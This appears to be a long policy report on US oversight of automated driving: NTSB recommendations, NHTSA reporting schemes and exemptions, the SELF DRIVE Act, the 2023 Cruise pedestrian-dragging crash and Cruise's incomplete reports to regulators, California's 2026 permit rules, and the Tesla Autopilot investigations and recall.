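The reports also differed greatly in substance. An NTSB investigator told the board that some contained a good amount of detail while others read like marketing brochures. This is roughly what one would expect of a voluntary scheme that nobody checks, since companies gain a little from describing good procedures and can write vaguely about poor ones or not report at all.

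In a letter to NHTSA that December, the NTSB (2019) recommended that the agency require a self-assessment from anyone who tests, or intends to test, a developmental automated driving system on public roads (recommendation H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA set up a process for ongoing evaluation of these self-assessments, to determine whether each plan had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator's attention (H-19-48). The board recommended a stronger measure to Arizona, a permit that depends on expert review, but did not ask NHTSA to approve or refuse tests.

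NHTSA has kept the self-assessments voluntary. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of 13 March 2026, 33 companies had filed one since 2017 and 24 of the assessments were public. H-19-47 remains unfulfilled, so the process in H-19-48 has no mandatory reports to evaluate.

### A public map and compulsory crash reports

NHTSA launched another voluntary scheme, the AV TEST initiative, in June 2020 with nine companies and eight states. Its website maps where companies are testing and can show dates, routes and numbers of vehicles. Participation later grew to 19 states and 38 other organisations, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*. A truckers' association asked NHTSA to make reporting compulsory and collect safety data, but the agency replied that both changes were outside the project's scope. The site therefore does not show whether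 anyone checks that companies' safety drivers are watching the road.

In December 2020 NHTSA published the notice on a possible safety framework discussed earlier. Its previous regulatory notices had mostly dealt with unusual vehicle designs, such as cars without pedals, but in this one NHTSA asked how it might assess the driving itself. It proposed to focus on four functions: sensing the surroundings, perceiving what is there, planning a response, and controlling the vehicle. Uber's software failed at perception and planning in Tempe. The agency wanted tests of these functions and checks on the developer's process, such as its hazard analysis. In the meantime it would use its power to investigate defects to deal with unreasonable risks. More than five years after the comment period closed, NHTSA had not taken the framework beyond that first notice.

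The Standing General Order of 2021 was NHTSA's first major departure from voluntary reporting. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), before the order the agency learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news stories, the police or companies that chose to mention them. The compulsory reports let its staff question a company quickly and open investigations. Companies also risk penalties if they mislead the agency, as Cruise did with a false report about a 2023 crash.

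NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June 2025. It extended some deadlines and stopped requiring reports of types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up, or in which the automation was unlikely to have contributed much. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

Crash reports come too late to replace the review the NTSB wanted. They also can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate, because the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in 1 million miles, but its list of crashes is ten times as long.

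In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme called AV STEP, which would have come closer to H-19-48. Companies that joined would supply information for future standards and let the agency evaluate how their vehicles performed, and in return they might receive exemptions from existing standards. But AV STEP would also be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out. NHTSA was still analysing comments on the proposal in March 2026. That July, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote to Congress asking for a voluntary pilot programme with power to override state laws. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Duffy also called for "mandatory Safety Management Systems".

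### The case against early standards

The objections NHTSA raised in 2020, that the technology was immature and hard to measure, remain. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the libertarian Reason Foundation, says in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that there is still no agreement on a suitable performance standard or on how to test for it. The Congressional Research Service also found no consensus among developers and researchers on how to assess the safety of these systems.

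Standards can also keep designs from changing, because they often outlast the machines they were written for. Federal rules required someone to place warning devices on the road around a broken-down truck, which is impossible when nobody is on board. In 2023 Waymo's former trucking division and Aurora asked permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to both. The Biden administration refused. Aurora went to court and obtained a limited waiver in October 2025, which it had to renew every three months. The federal trucking agency did not announce that it was allowing driverless trucks to use the beacons until the autumn of 2026, as Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* mentions.

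This is good evidence against detailed equipment rules, but much weaker evidence against H-19-47, which would have required companies to submit plans that they wrote themselves and could revise as their designs changed. Even without an agreed measure of driving skill, NHTSA could have noticed that a company had no way to check whether its safety drivers were awake.

### What waiting might cost

The most serious objection to early standards is that delay leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated this effect in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They used 500 combinations of assumptions about factors such as how quickly the cars would improve and spread. In the short term, allowing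 earlier sale saved more lives in nearly all conditions. In the long term, it did so in every combination they explored, often by more than half a million lives.

A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows how a small initial advantage can lead to such a large number. Suppose D people would die on the roads each year without automation, and automated cars drive a share s of all miles with a fatality rate lower by a fraction r. They then save D × s × r lives a year. About 39,300 people died on American roads in 2024. If automated cars drove 10 percent of the miles and were 10 percent safer, they would save about 390 lives a year.

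Most of the benefit comes later. If the cars eventually drive every mile at 90 percent lower risk, and a strict policy delays their entire rollout by T years, the total loss approaches D × 0.9 × T. A 15-year delay would lose about 530,000 lives by this formula. The actual loss would be lower because the first cars would be less safe than later ones, but the delay still matters far more than the safety of the earliest models.

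The same formula also supports caution. If a careless launch caused a crash that turned the public against automated cars and set back their adoption by T years, as many people would die as in any other delay of that length. The permissive policy is better only if customers and politicians tolerate the early crashes. A traffic model cannot show whether they would, because that depends on public opinion.

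RAND's permissive policy also has a threshold, so someone has to determine when a car has reached it. In 2016, Kalra and another colleague, Susan Paddock, had shown why this is difficult. If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car with the same fatality rate has a probability of e^(−1.09n) of driving n hundred million miles without a death. This falls to 5 percent at n = 2.75. A developer would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers. By a similar calculation, a developer whose cars were 10 percent safer would need more than 20 billion miles for an even chance of proving it. Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up much faster, but it is only indirect evidence about deaths.

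An average can also hide who bears the risk. A car could be 10 percent safer overall because it protects its passengers well, yet be more dangerous to pedestrians. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety advocates are concerned that pedestrian detection may underperform in a variety of situations.

The longer a compulsory review holds back cars, the more the argument from delay counts against it. On the assumptions above, holding back every company's cars for even six months would lead to almost 18,000 more deaths, but there would be few or none if officials did the review while the developer was still testing. RAND compared standards for selling cars, so its results have little bearing on whether someone should check a test plan for a prototype like Uber's. The United States has had no federal standard for driving competence in all this time, yet robotaxis still serve only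 some cities. Technical difficulty and cost have probably delayed them more than federal safety reviews have, although rules written for human drivers have obstructed some designs.

### Federal approval for cars without steering wheels

Some robotaxis need federal permission because of their equipment. Zoox's robotaxi has no conventional controls and does not meet all the federal standards. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Before granting such an exemption, the agency must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

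NHTSA now also attaches an "operational authorization" to exemptions of this kind, with conditions suited to what the system can currently do. NHTSA might first permit slow driving in a small area, then widen the permission as the technology improves or change the terms if a safety problem arises. This is in effect a federal permit, and it handles software updates better than a single test before sale would. However, companies do not need one if their vehicles meet the existing standards, so they can avoid this federal review by keeping the steering wheel and pedals, even if nobody uses them. Most Level 4 vehicles on the road have kept these controls and meet the standards.

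Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing the requirements that make exemptions necessary. Its researchers examined 81 safety standards, most of which assume a human driver, to see how they could apply to new designs. The agency has since proposed changes to the rules on gear shifting, windscreen wipers, tyre labels and brakes, and in October 2026 it proposed changes to the lighting rules. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the lighting proposal would stop requiring some manual controls and set a standard for optional cyan lamps that identify an automated vehicle.

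Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to keep the performance requirements and remove only the restrictions on design. A driverless car would still have to meet the braking requirements, but it would not need a pedal. This is sensible, since a mirror is useless in a car that nobody drives, but NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the changes are complete. Unless something replaces them, the agency will lose its only opportunity to set conditions on a robotaxi before it carries paying passengers.

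### Tests of driving behaviour

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intends to replace voluntary safety reports with tests of "behavioral competencies", which are driving skills such as giving way to a pedestrian or recognising a closed lane. It announced the plan after robotaxis drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. According to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to identify the competencies that need testing, choose objective and repeatable tests for them, and find measures that predict and track safety for each one.

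In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Predictable tests suit self-certification, but developers can tune their software to a scenario if they know exactly where the dummy will step into the road. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research that might help, including tests that put virtual objects in front of a real car. Testers could then vary a scenario many times without building each version on a track. The agency is also studying independent trip recorders, which could be used to check a company's account of how its cars behave on the road.

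The timetable looks optimistic. NHTSA planned to publish its first notice on the tests in October 2026, but the two regulatory actions it announced late that month concerned tyres and lighting. Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In July 2026, a $5 million research consortium was announced that is meant to supply data for the standards, but it will run for three years and so probably finish after that term ends. An agency must normally publish a detailed proposal and consider comments on it before issuing a final rule, and NHTSA's 2020 framework never reached that stage.

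### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. Under the bill, a manufacturer would have to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle that uses one. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. It would include the manufacturer's hazard analyses and acceptance criteria, and explain how the system meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the limits of its operational design domain, responding to pedestrians and cyclists, and stopping safely when necessary. By September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a separate safety case for each version of the system.

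The manufacturer would not need anyone's approval, but it would have to keep the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. The bill would make the voluntary safety report mandatory and specify its contents, but would not ensure that an official read it before the vehicle reached the public. H-19-47 called for a duty to send NHTSA a plan before testing a prototype, and the bill contains no such duty.

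Three days later, a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), expanded the contents of a safety case to include a description of the company's safety management system and its procedures for assessing software changes and monitoring vehicles in use. These additions are all optional, so a company as disorganised as Uber's self-driving unit was in 2018 could leave them out.

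Under the bill, manufacturers would report crashes to a national repository. For the first five years, they would also report the miles their systems had driven each quarter, so that outsiders could calculate crash rates. For automated driving systems, this repository would replace the Standing General Order.

Under the bill, states could no longer prohibit the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, or run their own crash-reporting schemes. They would keep control of traffic law, registration and insurance. It is unclear from the text whether a state could still refuse a robotaxi company a permit to operate. If it could not, the bill might replace an official check in some states with a safety case that no official is required to read.

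Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced H.R. 7390 by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. By June the bill was still pending, and the committee had passed a separate vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on automated driving.

Legislation for automated trucks has advanced further. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require a safety case for these trucks (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer would have to show that its truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This test is more definite than the absence of unreasonable risk, but it again raises the problem of proving such a comparison before the trucks have driven enough miles.

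## The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Unlike Uber, which had needed no official's approval for its tests in Tempe, Cruise needed state permits and held all of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed it to run driverless cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission had allowed it to charge for rides.

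### Three permits

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment (operating outside a test programme). Only the first existed until 2 April 2018, when the rules reported in PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) took effect.

To test with a driver, a company needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and test drivers it had trained and certified as competent. It also had to report collisions and file an annual count of disengagements, when the system handed over control or the test driver took it. To test without a driver, the company had to certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions resembling their operational design domain, and that remote staff could communicate with the cars. It also had to give the police and fire services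 a plan for dealing with them. To obtain a deployment permit, it had to summarise its testing and certify that, based on the results, it judged the cars safe for public roads.

DMV staff reviewed the applications and could ask for more information or refuse a permit. But the state did not run its own driving test, and nearly all the evidence came from the applicant.

Disengagement counts were the closest thing to a public score, but they favoured riskier testing. Suppose two companies have equally capable cars. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and records 20 disengagements in 10,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a collision looks imminent, and records five. The second company appears four times as good, although it runs the greater risk. A system that hands over control too late, or fails to detect a problem at all, also scores better than one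 that hands over early. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the operator took hold of the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact, so until then the trip would have had a perfect score.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned, and Cruise released a redacted version of Exponent's report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the separate timelines in the inquiry's documents into one. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had no other evidence, and he advises readers to assume that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

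The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb, with a Nissan beside it. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Cruise's software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Koopman thinks this may have broken a Californian law on slowing down for pedestrians in crosswalks, but the point is arguable because the law also allows drivers to protect the pedestrian in some other way.

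The woman left the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software had already predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could end in a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A camera on the Cruise car recorded the first impact, but the car held its speed and then gently accelerated. The software lost track of her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and from then on it identified her only intermittently.

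The pedestrian entered the car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second. By the formula used for the Tempe crash, it needed to brake at 8.2² / (2 × 6.6), or about 5.1 metres per second squared, to stop in time, or at about 6.8 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can achieve either rate on dry pavement, which agrees with Exponent's finding that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. But the software did not command braking until 0.25 seconds before impact, when it reacted to an unidentified object in its path. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

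Few human drivers could have reacted within the half-second the software lost. Exponent acknowledged, however, that some would have braked or swerved. A driver who had just seen the Nissan hit a pedestrian a few feet away would also have had reason to slow down before the pedestrian reached the lane.

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again. To classify the collision, the software relied partly on its tracking data from just before impact, when the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. It identified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over. An error in the car's map also contributed to the car moving again.

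The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the motion, which made a wheel slip. The slipping triggered a degraded mode that gradually stopped the car 8.8 seconds after impact. Without this mode, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

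Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the crash belongs with the hazards that ISO 21448 covers. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

### Why a minimal risk condition need not be safe

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman points out that the risk need not be objectively minimal, and SAE states that its definitions are not a safety standard. The definition covers the state of the vehicle but not its surroundings, so a car parked at the kerb with a person under it would qualify.

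A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block a fire engine. Pulling over avoids both risks, but the car can do so safely only if its software has an accurate picture of its surroundings. That picture is least reliable just after a collision, when sensors may be damaged and a person may be too close for them to detect.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design because it had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis stranded in traffic. He proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, is unambiguous, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In San Francisco the wait would have been short, since Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. The rule would need exceptions, such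 as when a car has stopped on a railway crossing.

He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person in the car would very probably have prevented the dragging, but one crash is not enough evidence to tell whether the whole fleet still needed safety drivers.

### What Cruise told the authorities

On 25 October 2023, Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the Public Utilities Commission.

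Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it to the most serious category. One employee said the company had abandoned its written plan for such emergencies because it was "too manually intensive". Managers concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day. Engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, but the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it.

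While preparing to brief NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it at the meeting. Staff had planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event instead of describing it, and then answer questions. But the presenter's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video after the initial impact to take questions and did not resume it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the meeting.

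It is less clear what the DMV saw at its briefing. The department said the footage ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. All but one of Cruise's participants said they had shown the full video. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which version he played. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging. Nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

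The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Some facts support the finding on intent: NHTSA had the full video the same day, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. But Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, after senior members of their team knew that it had moved off again. According to second-hand testimony, an employee who attended the DMV briefing was also relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging.

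Quinn Emanuel's inquiry had serious limits. The firm's clients were the companies under examination. It interviewed no regulators, so it heard only Cruise's side of the disputed meeting. It left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's safety processes to engineers, and Exponent's analysis also excluded safety engineering practices. Cruise laid off a quarter of its workforce in December, before the investigators learned of two remote assistance operators who had described seeing the crash and the pullover. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. They were well placed to say what staff at the remote centre knew in the first minutes, though Quinn Emanuel did not think the interviews it had missed were essential.

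### Written reports and penalties

NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to report the crash in writing within a day and to update the report later. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. According to Koopman, the deputy general counsel approved a draft that omitted the dragging, although she had discussed it that morning. The second report repeated this account and said there were no updates. Cruise did not mention the dragging until its third report, in early November, after General Motors pressed it to.

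Cruise concluded that it had to report even less to California. By its reading of the rules, the state's collision report, which includes a written account, was required only for cars on a testing permit, and the crashed car had a deployment permit. On that reading, a company had to tell the state less about a crash once it moved from testing to deployment, even if its cars now carried paying customers without a driver.

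On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise halted its driverless cars and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. That November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent.

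General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was probably not the only cause. The two penalties totaled $2 million, a small sum for a company of this size. Losing the permits did more damage because it halted the service in Cruise's home city while the company was trying to expand.

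### California's rules of 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They keep the three permits but require much more evidence.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires even a company that tests with a driver to describe its safety case. The company must explain how it handles malfunctions and hazards that arise without a malfunction, and describe its safety management system with examples of incidents and how it dealt with them. The department reviews the substance of the application, may consult outside experts, and must refuse a permit if the company fails to correct a deficiency after a reasonable opportunity to do so. Uber had no formal safety plan in 2018, so it could hardly have met these requirements.

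The rules also set minimum test distances. A maker must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before applying to test it without one. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of driverless testing before driverless deployment. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. A company must complete further tests and submit a new application to drive in new areas or on new types of road.

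Routine software updates do not require such an application, but a company that applies for a testing permit must state which software version each vehicle runs. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that this would let the department trace risks to particular versions.

Officials also have more options when something goes wrong. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and its passenger was injured, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The department can now order such a reduction. Without suspending the whole permit, it can also require a person on board or limit where and when cars drive. For example, it can ban driving on one type of road or in certain weather.

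The testing rules no longer require disengagement counts. Companies instead report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. They must include the failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless, which removes one way to keep the count low. However, the rules define a system failure as a malfunction, so poor decisions by software that is working as designed may go unreported. Other monthly reports cover mileage, hard braking, and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane.

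Before a company can deploy its vehicles, it must still certify that its own tests have convinced it the vehicles are safe.

### Whether a permit test could have covered the crash

Cruise employees called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and hardly anyone would include all of it in a standard driving test. Long road trials would not help much either. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such an injury happens once in five million miles on average, a 50,000-mile trial has about a 1 percent chance of including one.

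A test does not have to reproduce the whole chain of events, though. The injuries were made worse because the car moved after hitting something it had not identified. On a closed track, a tester could let a car run into a soft dummy at low speed and check whether it stayed still afterward, without needing a second car or unlucky timing. The result would depend on where the dummy ended up, because Cruise's software went wrong when the woman was hidden from the lidar. The car might have passed a single trial with the dummy in plain view despite this flaw, so the tester would need to try several positions, including under the bumper.

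A reviewer might have found the flaw sooner by asking how the software determined what the car had hit, and whether the car could move before a person had checked. California's new rules do not clearly require applicants to answer these questions. The safety case must include a section on "post crash vehicle response", but the items listed under it are communication, support for the people involved, and data collection. Applicants must also explain how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and a careful official could raise the questions there.

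Some of the new requirements might encourage pulling over, the behaviour that injured the woman in San Francisco. A company applying for deployment must describe how its cars stop safely after a system failure, including how they move out of traffic lanes where practicable. During driverless testing, it must report a car that stays in a lane until someone collects it, but not one that reaches the kerb. Cars stopped in traffic are a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but these rules give an engineer who wants a good record a reason to make the car pull over.

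### What mandatory reporting added

Compulsory reporting did not give the authorities a prompt and accurate account of the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports, and NHTSA learned of it from the video. The reports also did not cover every worrying incident. On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, citing four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media.

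The duty to report did make the omission punishable. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to tell the press anything, and Cruise faced no comparable penalty for what it told reporters. The same omission in a federal report led to both the consent order and the criminal fine.

California has since reduced its dependence on the federal system. Companies with testing permits must send the state the full text of their federal crash reports, and must keep reporting on the same terms if NHTSA withdraws its order. The California DMV can also demand video and sensor data, which are harder to slant than a written summary. But both the DMV's earlier *Order to Adopt* and the new rules require the crash recorder to store sensor data only from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian between 1.8 and 8.8 seconds after the collision.

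## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise: driver assistance sold to the public

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, which steer the car while the driver supervises. Tesla and Ford needed no state permits to sell cars with these systems, whereas Cruise needed three to carry passengers in driverless cars. Untrained customers therefore do the supervising that Uber assigned to paid operators in Tempe.

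### Selling a system that no standard covers

No federal standard sets minimum requirements for how well a Level 2 system steers or how it checks that the driver is watching the road. Ford could therefore self-certify its Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise and start selling it. Federal advice is also limited. The Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

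The manufacturer therefore decides which roads the system can be used on, how fast it will go, how it monitors the driver's attention and what it does when that attention lapses.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. He had set the speed at 74 mph, according to EHS Today (2017), and neither he nor the car braked.

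Autopilot monitored attention by measuring torque, the turning force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, it was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque for 25 seconds, about 1 percent of that time. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a trend of safety defects. It noted that drivers who ignored Autopilot's alerts could now lose the function for the rest of the drive. The NTSB was more critical that September. It blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, but also found that Autopilot's design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against, according to ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*. The board asked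 six carmakers for software that prevents use in conditions the system was not designed for and for a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged.

Both weaknesses soon reappeared in Tesla crashes. On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a barrier at a highway interchange in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) found that Autopilot had steered the car into the wedge of pavement between the highway and an exit ramp. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not react. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) describes a 2019 crash in which another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, on a five-mile stretch of road with about 34 intersections and private driveways.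 Autopilot was not designed for such a road, but the driver could still use it there.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International and then make them mandatory. SAE showed little interest. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it could write the standards without SAE, but it had not proposed any when the NTSB reported in March 2026. By then the board considered that five of the six carmakers had responded acceptably to its request for better sensing.

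### What 956 crash reports showed

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. According to its notice, the agency widened the inquiry in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising the system.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Staff set aside 377 of them because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total. In 145, the car lost traction, and in 111, the driver had apparently cancelled the automated steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

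For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. In the 135 incidents with braking data, 82 percent of drivers never braked or did so only in the last second. These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks, which suggests that the checks did not measure attention very well.

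The figures do not show whether Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver. No crash is reported when drivers correct the system's errors in time, and Tesla received few automatic reports of crashes that did not set off an airbag or similar device. NHTSA relied instead on how avoidable the crashes were. A study of Nissan and BMW cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, provides better evidence on crash rates. According to the NTSB, the study found no safety benefit from Level 2 systems beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

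NHTSA also compared Autopilot with competing systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak attention checks with few limits on use. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, while competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed steering. The agency thought Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name Autopilot could lead them to trust the system too much.

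### The recall of December 2023

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. It covered about 2.03 million vehicles and consisted of a software update. Tesla acknowledged that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

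| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that automated steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes steering and cruise control switch off together |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop watching later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
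| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in Models 3 and Y |

None of these changes confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, as the NTSB had requested in 2017.

A recall of this kind in effect tests a product after it has been sold. Customers use the product, the regulator looks for a pattern in their crashes, the maker changes the product, and later crashes indicate whether the change helped. This can reveal behaviour that nobody would have seen on a test track. But it is slow (the recall came 28 months after the second investigation opened), and people are injured while the evidence accumulates.

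The results can also be hard to interpret. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) mentions 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, or between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, the agency had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. The later rate is about three-quarters lower, but the two are hard to compare because the later count was preliminary and covered only updated cars, and nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

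In direct tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. On cars already sold, the optional setting was off by default, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again while driving. Tesla had also changed the post-activation monitoring since releasing it. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

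In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot and make sure Tesla corrected any defects. The NTSB still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026, although it considered NHTSA's response acceptable. By then, ArcaMax reported, NHTSA was also investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In mid-2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, because the danger to drivers appeared to be low.

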